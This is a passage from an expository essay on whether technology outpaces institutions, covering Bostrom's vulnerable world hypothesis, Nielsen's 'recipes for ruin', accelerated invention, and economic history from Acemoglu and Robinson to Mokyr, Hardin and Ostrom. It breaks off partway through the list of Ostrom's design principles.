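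He saw little hope in banning the dangerous technologies. Useful and harmful techniques are so closely related that governments had rarely kept military science separate from open science for more than about five years. A ban would also need worldwide enforcement, because any country that broke it could gain a military advantage. But nations would accept an authority strong enough to enforce the ban only after settling their main conflicts, so they could not rely on that authority to settle those conflicts.

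Von Neumann wanted war to end but doubted that fear of destruction would end it. He thought the world would need new political forms, which he did not describe, and "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". The most hopeful answer he could give was that humanity had come through similar tests before. Simon also argued from past survival, and the argument is no stronger when von Neumann makes it.

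Some of von Neumann's forecasts were badly wrong. He thought energy might be free within a few decades and that people would probably be intervening in the climate on a huge scale. The argument that technology outruns institutions depends on how fast technology moves, which forecasters can overestimate as easily as underestimate. There has also been no nuclear war since he wrote, although historians dispute how much of this was luck.

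### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Von Neumann feared technology in general. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom tries to specify what kind of invention present institutions could not handle. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than care. He uses "technology" broadly enough to include institutions, so even an ideology could be a black ball.

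Bostrom's best-known example is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead make one from a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have persuaded many colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. A government could shut down physics departments, but students would guess the reason and foreign scientists would make the same discovery. After a few cities were destroyed, the authorities might confiscate glass and batteries and search homes constantly. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live without electricity under strict surveillance. In the pessimistic version, factions fight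 civil wars with nuclear weapons.

The hypothesis itself is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition, which describes the present world, has three features:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes it.
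- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve global collective problems, particularly when states think their vital security is at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, now about 1.2 billion, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts more than a decade. Humanity could recover from such a loss, so the threshold is well short of an existential catastrophe, which means extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. He sets it there because he wants to know what harm would be bad enough to justify drastic changes in how people govern themselves.

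He describes four types of vulnerability, which differ in why the devastation happens.

| Type | Cause of the devastation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk that its users misjudge | A physics experiment sets off a reaction that destroys the planet |
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Easy nukes |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to use destructive power | A nuclear first strike becomes safe for the attacker |
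| 2b | Very many actors have incentives to do slight damage that adds up | Global warming of 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3 |

The hidden risk is more realistic than the example suggests. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, to yield six megatons. It yielded fifteen, because a form of lithium they had assumed would not react supplied much of the energy. A decade earlier, scientists had calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom remarks that it was lucky the mistake was in the calculation of the bomb's yield and not the one about the atmosphere.

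If nuclear weapons were easy to make, the danger would depend on how much harm one attack could do and how hard it was to carry out. If five moderately skilled people needed a year to make one small bomb, most cities would probably escape. But a single success would be a global catastrophe if the same five people could make a germ that killed billions.

The other two types don't require madmen. During the Cold War, each superpower hid missiles in submarines, so neither could hope to escape retaliation by striking first. If a new invention had made submarines easy to track, each side would have had reason to strike before the other did. With extreme warming, each polluter faces the same choice as Bob and Sally with their radio station, and gains by leaving the sacrifice to others.

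Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### How wider access raises the risk

A simple calculation shows why easy nukes would be so dangerous. The numbers are an illustration and not an estimate. Suppose each person able to cause a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year, independently of everyone else. The chance that at least one of *n* such people does it is

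1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ.

Even if nobody becomes more malicious, the yearly risk rises from about 0.1 per cent with 1,000 capable people to about 9.5 per cent with 100,000 and about 63 per cent with a million.

In reality, the chance would differ from person to person. Specialists in a few laboratories have completed training and can undergo background checks, but such checks become impractical when anyone can do the work. Some people certainly want to cause mass destruction. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, tried in the 1980s and 1990s to obtain weapons that could kill almost everyone. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would be willing to destroy a city whatever the punishment.

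Bostrom reckons that halving the number of such people might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive the technology will be. Suppose that devastating civilisation might take anywhere from one attacker to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. If the world contains 10,000 willing attackers, devastation is certain. With 5,000, its probability is still log₁₀(5,000)/4, or about 92 per cent.

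### Recipes for ruin

These calculations matter only if some technology puts mass destruction within easy reach. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, asks whether there are "recipes for ruin", meaning cheap, simple instructions that a person or small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. On the contrary view, which he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, people are extremely unlikely to gain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if they govern themselves no better than they do now. Nielsen says he implicitly believed this for most of his life.

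Nielsen's main reason for doubt is that dangerous possibilities can be invisible until people understand the science. Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer of the Second World War, said, as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would never have seen one. But magnesium burns in carbon dioxide, and once they had learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, any of them might set the whole surface alight. Nielsen has made only rough checks of the chemistry.

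Nielsen calculates that buying the energy of a one-kiloton explosion as electricity would cost only around $50,000. Nuclear weapons are hard to make because of the materials they require, and nobody could have known that before studying the physics.

No simple recipe has come about by chance in the billions of years of the earth's history, but this is only weak evidence that none exists. Nielsen argues that matter can take so many forms that only a tiny fraction have arisen by chance, whereas people who understand what they are looking for can search much more efficiently. This is a good reason to give the lack of past accidents little weight, but it does not show that a recipe exists.

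In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Nielsen goes further and says that under existing institutions people will probably discover recipes for ruin one day. He does not argue for this in detail because he thinks that would require conveying a whole scientific culture. He suspects that intuitions about it vary with training, since physicists and chemists, unlike economists, have often seen simple rules produce violent surprises. Better evidence would be hard to obtain safely, because the most convincing way to prove that a recipe exists would be to produce it.

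### A century of invention in a decade

Institutions could also fall behind if technology speeds up, even without a black ball. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine all the inventions and discoveries of 1925 to 2025 arriving by 1935. Astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the United States bombs Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

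If everything sped up equally, including thought and conversation, history would take the same course in less time. But people can't think ten times faster, and many institutions have fixed timetables. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second version, in which technology advances at its actual pace but everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day, so human decisions lag behind. If invention had moved ten times faster during Ogburn's fifty-year delay, five centuries' worth of new machines would have arrived before the law had adapted to the first.

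There is some evidence that haste makes decisions worse. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations during the Cuban missile crisis, later wrote that if the government had been forced to decide within 24 hours, it would have chosen a much riskier course. But institutions can also be slow in an emergency. American regulators held a key meeting on the first COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the law requires 15 days' public notice.

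MacAskill and Moorhouse think the acceleration is likely, because AI systems able to replace human researchers would greatly increase the amount of research. They expect it to be uneven, with mathematics speeding up more than drug development, which depends on slow experiments. AI advisers might help people decide faster and better. MacAskill and Moorhouse claim that people should prepare for decisions they will have little time to make, but not that rapid progress would be worse overall.

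### Whether defences keep up

New technology also protects people. In Bostrom's terms, a vulnerability closes when people can afford a defence that keeps the damage tolerable. If defenders could stop 99 of every 100 attacks in the illustration above, the yearly risk from a million capable people would fall from 63 per cent to about 1 per cent. Over a century, that would still add up to a risk of about 63 per cent.

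Nielsen now thinks that whether recipes for ruin exist depends on a technology's surroundings as well as on the laws of physics, which he at first thought settled the question. A germ that would devastate one population may hardly affect an immune one, and fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials, firefighters and building laws. It therefore matters a great deal whether the defence arrives before the weapon. Nielsen allows that some recipes might be nearly impossible to defend against in any surroundings, and Bostrom likewise warns that destruction may keep the advantage even when technology is fully mature. Nobody knows how many technologies are like this, so the spread of defences makes the hypothesis less likely but doesn't refute it.

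The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the danger is growing. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he says he has yet to see any data showing that individuals and small groups are becoming more destructive, whether with guns, bombs, poison, germs or computers. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that one person working alone could kill no more people than 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who compared weapons by a standard index of lethality. Sandberg found that weapons grew deadlier at an accelerating rate up to the hydrogen bomb, but that an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon were about equally deadly per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large teams to support them. He found no strong trend in the damage done by small groups.

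Hanson's evidence is a serious problem for anyone who thinks ordinary progress is steadily making everyone capable of mass destruction. It counts for less against Bostrom's hypothesis, which concerns all the technologies people might ever invent. In the easy-nukes story, the damage done by individuals would have stayed flat until the year of the discovery. The evidence is therefore a reason to doubt that the world is becoming more vulnerable now, but only a weak reason to think it never will.

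### Whether the remedy is the greater danger

Bostrom concludes that only much stronger policing and global governance could protect the world against most black balls. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers review the recordings and send police or drones where necessary. He calculates that monitoring everyone would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. Surveillance at home would not stop states from attacking one another, so he thinks the world would also need an authority able to restrain them. This authority would not have to be democratic, and could in theory be a single dominant superpower.

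Bostrom acknowledges that despots could use such surveillance to prevent rebellion, and that an intolerant majority could use it to crush unusual ways of life. He adds that if a harmful ideology took hold in a world government, political progress might end for good, because nobody could try an alternative and show that it worked better. This would be a form of lock-in, in which particular values or institutions become so entrenched that they last indefinitely.

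Bostrom's low threshold for devastation strengthens this objection. Civilisation might recover from losing 15 per cent of its people, but by definition it would not escape a permanent tyranny. Someone who cares mainly about the very long run could therefore accept the vulnerable world hypothesis and still reject Bostrom's remedy, unless the likely disaster were much worse than his threshold requires. Bostrom offers no overall verdict. He says the case for stronger governance grows roughly in proportion to the probability that the hypothesis is true, but he does not estimate that probability.

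Hanson thinks Bostrom has weighed only the benefits of strong government. Bostrom says little about the drawbacks because people already know them well, but Hanson replies that anyone searching for unfamiliar benefits should search equally hard for unfamiliar harms. He adds that lawyers warn against making laws to fit extreme cases, and that people may be unable to weigh unlikely disasters that call for more government against equally unlikely ones that call for less.

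Bostrom doubts that waiting for clear evidence of a black ball would work, although it would avoid giving up freedom unnecessarily. A surveillance system would take many years to build, and a dangerous discovery might spread within days. States could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused, but he concedes that its existence would make oppression more likely.

Nielsen hopes for a way out of this choice. He observes that technology companies know far more about people than the East German secret police did, yet seem to have done much less harm to individuals. Governments have usually designed surveillance to protect themselves, with little outside oversight, so he thinks better designs may be possible. He proposes research into "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while giving strong guarantees of liberty and privacy, but he has not said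 how it would work.

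## The case that institutions decide what technology does

Bostrom's cameras could protect people or oppress them, depending on who controls them. Some economists and historians think most technology is like this, with no built-in tendency to help or harm people. In their view, powerful people, acting within their society's rules, choose which ideas to develop, who may use them and who receives the gains. These writers worry more about whose interests laws serve than about laws changing too slowly, which was Ogburn's concern.

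### The rules of the game

In 1990 the economist Douglass North described institutions as the "rules of the game in a society", and firms, guilds and political parties as the players. Like Simon, he thought that much of the difference between rich and poor countries came from whether their rules let people profit from their work.

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson develop this idea in *Why Nations Fail* (2012). They call institutions inclusive when they protect most people's property and give most people a say in government, and extractive when a small elite holds power and uses it to take what others produce. Extractive rules are puzzling, because an elite could presumably take more from a rich country than from a poor one. Acemoglu and Robinson shared the 2024 economics prize with Simon Johnson, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize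 in Economic Sciences* (2024) sets out a simple model of their answer to this puzzle.

Suppose 20 people rule a society of 100. Everyone can earn 10 a year in modern business, or 6 in backward work that is easier to hide. The rulers can seize everything the others earn in modern business, but only half of what they earn in backward work. The other 80 people therefore choose backward work, earn 6 each and keep 3. Each ruler ends up with 22: 10 from his own business and 12 as his share of what the rulers seize. The society produces 680 a year, when it could produce 1,000 if everyone worked in modern business.

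A bargain could make everyone richer. If the rulers took only half of modern earnings, their subjects would keep 5 each and every ruler would have 30. But once people had moved into modern business, the rulers would do better by taking everything. Their subjects can foresee this, so they don't believe a promise to take only half. The subjects could instead offer the rulers a pension to step down, but they would have no reason to pay it once the rulers had gone.

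The threat of revolt can break the deadlock. If a revolution destroyed 60 per cent of everyone's assets, each person would be left with 4. The subjects would revolt, because 4 is better than 3. The rulers would rather give everyone the vote, which lets them keep their own 10 instead of 4. Acemoglu and Robinson explain the spread of voting rights in nineteenth-century Europe this way.

### Evidence from the colonies

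Rich countries tend to have better institutions, but that does not prove that institutions made them rich. Rich countries may be able to afford better courts, or a third factor such as climate may affect both wealth and institutions. In 2001 Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson looked for something that had shaped institutions long ago and affected incomes today only through those institutions, and they chose the death rates of early European settlers.

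Few Europeans settled where malaria and yellow fever killed most newcomers, and the colonial powers set up governments there to extract resources quickly. Europeans moved in large numbers to places where settlers could survive, and they established laws that protected themselves. Many of these institutions outlasted independence. Local people were largely immune to the diseases, so the diseases themselves should not explain why some of these countries are poor now.

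Across 64 former colonies, a one-standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of settler mortality was associated with 47 per cent lower income per person in 1995. Property owners also had less protection against seizure where settler mortality had been higher. The pattern remained when the economists controlled for latitude, religion and colonising country.

Albouy challenges the mortality figures behind *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* in a critique with the same main title. He points out that Acemoglu and his colleagues gave 36 of the 64 countries death rates from other countries, typically on mistaken or conflicting evidence. They also combined the deaths of labourers and bishops with those of soldiers, who were often on campaign, in a way that favoured their hypothesis. When Albouy corrected for these problems, the link between mortality and insecure property was no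 longer robust, and the estimated effect of institutions on income became too uncertain to be useful.

In *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further* (2011), Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson agree that a few extremely high death rates are a concern. But in a 2012 version of the reply, they object that Albouy would discard almost 60 per cent of the sample, including all of Latin America, despite a good deal of specific information about those places. Their main results hold when they leave out Africa or cap death rates at 250 per thousand a year.

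In 2004 the economist Edward Glaeser and his colleagues raised another objection, which better mortality data would not settle. They argued that settlers brought their education and skills with them as well as their laws. Skills and institutions both affect growth, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences concedes that they are very hard to separate. It advises taking the exact estimate of the effect of institutions "with a grain of salt".

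A second study by Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson bears more directly on technology. Among former colonies, the places that were richest in 1500 tend to be relatively poor now. A country where the share of people living in towns was 5 percentage points higher in 1500 had about a third less income per person in 1995. Countries that Europeans did not colonise show no such reversal. The reversal began in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, when industrial machinery was appearing. If plunder alone had caused it, the richer colonies should have fallen behind much earlier. The timing suggests that extractive rules did the most harm when there were new technologies to adopt. However, "inclusive" here describes the rules for settlers, since many of the original inhabitants did not survive colonisation.

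### Why incumbents block inventions

Ruling elites may also fear that new technology will make other people strong enough to challenge them. Condorcet put great faith in the printing press, but *Why Nations Fail* describes how slowly printing spread in the Ottoman Empire. The government did not license a Muslim-run press to print in Arabic script until 1727, almost three centuries after Gutenberg, and that press issued only 17 books before its founder stopped work in 1743. Acemoglu and Robinson blame a ban that sultans had imposed to keep control of ideas. The case is less clear than the book suggests, because some historians doubt that the early ban existed and point to weak demand for printed books.

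Businesses have a similar motive, which Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt described mathematically in 1992. Their model starts from creative destruction, the economist Joseph Schumpeter's term for the way new products ruin the makers of old ones. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Sustained economic growth through technological progress* (2025) explains the model, for which Aghion and Howitt shared that year's economics prize.

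Suppose a firm makes a profit of π a year, the interest rate is r, and each year there is a chance z that a competitor will invent something better and take all its customers. The firm's value v is this year's profit plus the discounted value of surviving into the next:

v = π + (1 − z)v/(1 + r), so v = π(1 + r)/(r + z).

A firm that makes a profit of $10 million a year and faces no threat is worth $210 million at an interest rate of 5 per cent. If it has a 10 per cent chance of losing its market each year, it is worth only $70 million. A patent does not help, because it cannot keep customers from abandoning the product. A law that kept competitors out would remove the risk, so the owners would gain by paying anything up to $140 million for it.

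Everyone else would lose if established firms kept newcomers out. If inventors improve 10 per cent of products each year, and each improvement makes a product 20 per cent better, the economy grows by 2 per cent a year. In the basic model, this growth stops when newcomers can't enter, because established firms have too little reason to innovate. A 20 per cent improvement would raise an existing firm's value from $70 million to $84 million, a gain of $14 million. A newcomer with the same improvement would gain the whole $84 million. Real firms do improve their own products, and later versions of the model allow for this, but established firms still have a motive to keep rivals out.

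The newcomer's profit also overstates its contribution, since $70 million of the $84 million comes from the firm it ruins. Inventors can therefore put too much effort into taking one another's customers. They can also do too little research, because they earn nothing from later inventions that build on their own. Most estimates suggest that rich economies as a whole do too little research, though some industries may do too much.

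### Cardwell's law

The historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 prize, has collected cases of such resistance that long predate modern business. In 1397 Cologne forbade its tailors to use machines that pressed pinheads. In 1561 Nuremberg's city council, influenced by the metal-turners' guild, attacked Hans Spaichl, a coppersmith who had improved the lathe. Danzig's city council reportedly had the inventor of a ribbon loom secretly drowned in 1579.

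Mokyr uses this resistance to explain Cardwell's law, the historian Donald Cardwell's observation that no nation has stayed technologically creative for more than a historically short period before another overtook it. In Mokyr's account, each wave of invention gives people skills, equipment and reputations that the next wave threatens. Innovators therefore come to resist further innovation, and over time they learn to use guilds, councils and courts to protect themselves. China led Europe in technology until the fourteenth century, but its imperial court controlled much of the innovation there and could end long-distance exploration by decree after 1430.

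No single ruler could have stopped all of Europe from exploring. Mokyr argues that Europe's division into rival states helped it escape Cardwell's law, the pattern that no society stays technologically creative for long, because an inventor or a heretic who had to flee one state could often find a patron in another. But Europe had been divided for centuries, so this does not explain why growth took off only around 1800.

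Mokyr explains this by changes in knowledge. Earlier craftsmen often knew that a technique worked without knowing why, so they could improve it only by trial and error and soon ran out of improvements. During the Enlightenment, scientists began to study what craftsmen did, and craftsmen began to use what scientists learned. Britain also had an unusually large number of skilled mechanics. Mokyr, Morgan Kelly and Cormac Ó Gráda compared 41 English counties and found that industry grew where mechanical skills were high and wages were low. Literacy, banks and nearby coal explained little of the difference between counties.

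The evidence complicates the story that good rules come first. Mokyr and Ralf Meisenzahl studied 759 British mechanics and engineers who improved or installed new machines, and 40 per cent of them never took out a patent. Secure rights to an invention evidently weren't the only motive. Self-interest doesn't explain every delay in adopting new methods, either. In the 1840s the physician Ignaz Semmelweis urged doctors to disinfect their hands. Many were insulted by the suggestion that they spread disease, but Semmelweis also couldn't explain why disinfection worked. Doctors accepted such measures in the 1870s, after Louis Pasteur and Joseph Lister had supplied an explanation.

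Politics still mattered in Britain, because somebody had to overrule the people machines threatened. Mokyr argues that Parliament did this, as a place where different interests could bargain and the winners could compensate the losers. But Parliament represented only the top layer of society, and Britain escaped Cardwell's law partly because the workers who stood to lose had no vote. When textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines between 1811 and 1816, the government sent troops, and in 1812 Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death. Farm workers rioted in the 1830s, more often in places that had adopted the threshing machines whose slow spread Crawford describes.

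### Whether progress can end again

John Hassler, who chaired the 2025 prize committee, warned that economic growth cannot be taken for granted. "We must uphold the mechanisms that underlie creative destruction," he said, according to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences 2025*. The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey argues similarly in *How Progress Ends* (2025), but doubts that any single set of institutions can keep progress going.

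Frey distinguishes between discovering new technologies and using them on a large scale. Discovery needs decentralisation because nobody knows in advance which idea will work, so an inventor turned down by one backer must be able to try another. Once people know what works, a capable bureaucracy or a few big firms can often spread it faster. The Soviet Union industrialised quickly by building giant factories to known designs, but its planners coped badly with computing, where the best designs were still unknown. Japan caught up with the West through close cooperation between government and large companies, then fell behind the United States in software and the internet.

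Frey argues that countries stagnate because the officials and firms that did well in one phase have the power to resist the changes the next phase requires. He thinks this could now happen to both leading powers. In China, the central government has tightened its control over the private firms and local experiments that drove earlier growth. In the United States, large companies have become better at shaping regulation and buying up rivals.

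Some American figures fit Frey's worry. Since the mid-2000s, firms have opened and closed less often and workers have moved between jobs less, while productivity growth has slowed, though this does not prove that one decline caused the other. China is harder for him to explain, because its companies have become world leaders in batteries and electric cars under an increasingly centralised government. Frey can credit fierce competition among those companies, but he then needs a clear way to tell how much decentralisation is enough, or his theory will fit any outcome.

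### How owners choose machines

Powerful people shape technology both by blocking new machines and by choosing which kinds to build. In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Johnson argue that higher productivity does not guarantee gains for workers, because employers hire based on what one more worker would add, not on average output per worker.

Suppose ten workers make 100 shirts a day. A better sewing machine might let each worker make 15 shirts instead of 10. Another worker would then add 15 shirts, so employers would have a reason to hire more people and raise wages to attract them. An automatic machine might instead let two workers make the same 100 shirts. Output per worker would rise from 10 to 50, but a third worker would add nothing, and eight people would need other jobs. Workers as a whole can still benefit if automation makes shirts so cheap that people buy many more of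 them, or if new industries need workers. Acemoglu and Johnson worry most about machines that replace workers while barely lowering costs, since these destroy jobs and create little new wealth.

Employers can also use technology to watch their workers. Suppose a worker could earn $450 a week elsewhere, and her employer, who can't observe how hard she works, pays her $500 so that she will be afraid to lose the job. If tracking software costs $10 a week, the employer can monitor her and cut her pay to $450. She works as hard as before and produces no more, but she loses $50 a week, of which $40 goes to the employer and $10 to the software company.

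A law could forbid the software, and a union could refuse it or demand a share of the savings. Without either, the employer has a strong incentive to buy it. Acemoglu and Johnson think American employers have turned increasingly to automation and monitoring since about 1980, as unions have declined.

But bargaining power can also encourage employers to replace workers, because they save more by doing so when a union has raised wages. Some historians think high wages made labour-saving machines worth inventing in Britain, although the comparison of English counties suggests the opposite. Acemoglu and Johnson therefore want workers to have a say in how employers use technology, not just in pay. After the Second World War, for example, the American car workers' union pressed employers to train its members to operate new machines.

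### Engels' pause

The best-known test of whether workers share in progress is the Industrial Revolution. In 1845 Friedrich Engels wrote that English industrialists were growing rich on the misery of their workers. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, found figures that seemed to support him. Between 1780 and 1840, British output per worker rose by 46 per cent, but real wages, which are adjusted for the cost of living, rose by only 12 per cent. Profits' share of national income roughly doubled, from 20 per cent in the late eighteenth century to more than 40 per cent in the mid-nineteenth.

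Historians disagree about nearly all these numbers. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, recalculated the rise in output per worker by Allen's method and got 39 per cent. The 12 per cent rise in wages comes from the economic historian Charles Feinstein, and using Allen's cost-of-living index raises it to 18. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimate that wages rose 35 per cent, and Gregory Clark estimates 46.5. If Clark is right, wages grew faster than output and there was no pause. Allen finds Clark's series unconvincing, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of the two highest wage estimates.

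Even with the less hopeful wage figures, Crafts finds that workers' share of national income did not fall. It was about 56 per cent in 1800 and 60 per cent in 1860. Allen had adjusted wages for the prices of the things workers bought. Crafts argues that measuring their share of income requires the prices of everything the country produced, including cotton cloth and other exports that were rapidly becoming cheaper. A weaver's pay could therefore buy him little more at the shops but still be as large a share of what his employer's business earned. Profits rose from 17 per cent of national income in 1770 to 31 per cent in 1860, but mainly at the expense of landowners.

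Crafts adds that the population grew by 1.13 per cent a year between 1770 and 1820, much faster than before. He estimates that in earlier times such growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter. On this view, the new technology saved workers from a steep fall in living standards, although it did not make them much richer.

Workers' living standards therefore probably rose more slowly than output for decades, but it is doubtful that factory owners took a growing share of income from them. This makes the episode weaker evidence that machines enrich owners at workers' expense. Workers' welfare, however, depended on more than their wages. Many people worked longer hours than their parents had, under stricter discipline, and lived in crowded cities where many died young of disease.

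### Who spread the gains

Optimists can reply that the gains did eventually reach workers. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages rose by 123 per cent while output per worker rose by 90 per cent. Allen explains the change without politics. New machines raised the demand for capital, which raised profits. Owners saved much of their profit and invested it in more machines, buildings and railways. By mid-century there was enough capital to make full use of the new technology, and wages began to grow along with productivity. If he is right, slow wage growth helped fund the investment that later raised wages.

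Acemoglu and Johnson answer that the gains spread because both technology and politics changed. Railways created many new kinds of work as well as replacing old ones. Workers also organised. More than three million people signed the 1842 petition in which the Chartists, a mass movement of working people, demanded votes for all men. Parliament rejected it but later extended the vote in stages and gave trade unions legal protection.

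Wages began to rise around 1840, but most working men in the towns could not vote until 1867, and unions had no secure legal status until 1871. Political struggle therefore can't easily explain why wage growth began, though it may help explain why wages kept pace with output afterwards. It better explains other gains, such as the ten-hour limit that Parliament placed on the working day of women and young people in textile mills in 1847, after a long campaign that many mill owners opposed.

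The American South is a harder case for anyone who expects markets alone to spread the gains. In 1794 Eli Whitney patented the cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from seed. Cotton output soared, and planters grew rich and used the machine to extend slavery. The number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost four million in 1860. Investment did not raise their wages, because they had no right to be paid or to leave. It took a civil war and a constitutional amendment to free them. Slavery violates the economic freedom on which Simon's theory depends, as he could point out, but the planters had no reason to grant that freedom, and growing richer gave them more reason to refuse it.

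## The case that some problems have no technical solution

The cotton gin did so much harm because planters had power over the people who picked the cotton. But people with equal power can also ruin something they share, and some writers think no invention can stop them. In the 1960s the American physicist Alvin Weinberg thought engineers had made nuclear war and population growth more manageable, while the American ecologist Garrett Hardin thought neither problem had a technical solution.

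### The technological fix

Alvin Weinberg directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a government research centre that grew out of the wartime atomic bomb project. He coined the term "technological fix" in 1965, according to *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018). *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (Weinberg, 1966) argues for such fixes on the grounds that solving a social problem requires persuading many people to behave differently, while solving a technical problem takes far fewer decisions. Weinberg therefore looked for inventions that would remove or at least shrink a social problem without changing people's attitudes.

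The contraceptive pill works only if a woman remembers to take it every day, whereas she has to choose an intrauterine device only once. A safer car protects people even if they drive drunk. Weinberg even credited the hydrogen bomb with keeping a fragile peace, since it gave leaders a selfish reason to avoid war.

The history of car safety supports him. American road deaths fell from about 5.5 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1966 to about 1.2 in 2024. Campaigns against drunk driving helped, and Congress had to require safety features that manufacturers had been slow to fit. The technical fix therefore still needed an institution, but regulating a few companies is much easier than reforming millions of drivers.

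His favourite project, nuclear desalination, did less well. He expected huge nuclear plants to be turning seawater into fresh water within ten to twenty years, and eventually to sell it for less than ten cents per thousand gallons (roughly a dollar in today's money), cheap enough for farming. Sixty years later, the cheapest new desalination plants charge about $1.40, and they filter the water through membranes instead of using nuclear heat.

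Weinberg admitted that technological fixes tend to be incomplete and to replace one social problem with another. "Technology will never replace social engineering", he wrote, but it can buy time. A 2018 article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine describes him as careful when he wrote for social scientists but optimistic when he spoke to engineering graduates.

### Hardin's pasture

Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) starts from the judgement of two weapons experts, Jerome Wiesner and Herbert York, that the nuclear arms race had no technical solution. Hardin defined a technical solution as one that requires a change only in the techniques of the natural sciences, with little or no change in people's values. He argued that population growth has no such solution either, and used the example of a pasture open to everyone to explain why.

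Suppose ten herders share a pasture, and each cow is worth $220 minus $1 for every cow grazing there, because the animals get thinner as the pasture fills. The herders do best as a group with 110 cows. Each then owns 11 cows worth $110 apiece, or $1,210 in all. If one herder adds a twelfth cow, every cow's value drops to $109. His herd is now worth $1,308, so he gains $98. The other nine lose $11 each, or $99 between them, which leaves the group $1 worse off.

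The other herders can make the same calculation. All the herders keep adding cows until each has 20, at which point one more would no longer pay. The 200 cows are then worth only $20 apiece, so each herder has $400, a third of what he could have had. A charge of $99 for every cow beyond the eleventh would have stopped the first herder from adding more. Hardin called this kind of remedy "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon".

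Now suppose that a plant breeder develops a better grass, and a cow is worth $440 minus $1 for every cow on the pasture. Each herder ends up with 40 cows worth $40 each, or $1,600. Weinberg could point out that this is more than they could have earned from the old grass with perfect cooperation, while Hardin could reply that they are still wasting two-thirds of what the pasture could yield. The outcome on a real pasture could be worse, because the example assumes that the grass always grows back, and 400 cows might kill it.

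If cheap feed made it more profitable to keep cows in a barn, the herders would leave the pasture without any rule. Hardin's claim that the problem has no technical solution holds only while the costs and benefits of each choice stay the same, and technology often changes them. Solar power has become so cheap in many places that a company can save money by cutting its emissions. This is the best reply to Hardin, but it doesn't cover every case. Even with a very good machine, someone who pays to remove carbon dioxide from the air gets almost none of the benefit.

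### How users govern a commons

Hardin thought the users of a commons could not save it unless a government took control or someone divided it into private property. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, showed that many groups had managed without either. *Governing the commons* (Ostrom, 1990) describes shared pastures, forests and irrigation systems that had lasted from a hundred to more than a thousand years.

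Törbel, a Swiss village of about 600 people, has written records of its land dating from 1224. In 1483 the residents formed an association to regulate their mountain pasture, forests and waste land. A 1517 rule forbade anyone to send more cows up the mountain in summer than he could feed through the winter. Winter hay came from private plots, so a family could not expand its herd just by using more of the common. A local official fined offenders and kept half the money, which gave him a reason to look for them. Cheating was also hard to hide, because the villagers had to count the cows anyway to divide the cheese. The anthropologist Robert Netting found the rule still in force in the 1970s.

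Ostrom could not find any specific rule that all the successful groups shared. She found broader regularities instead, which she called design principles:

- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
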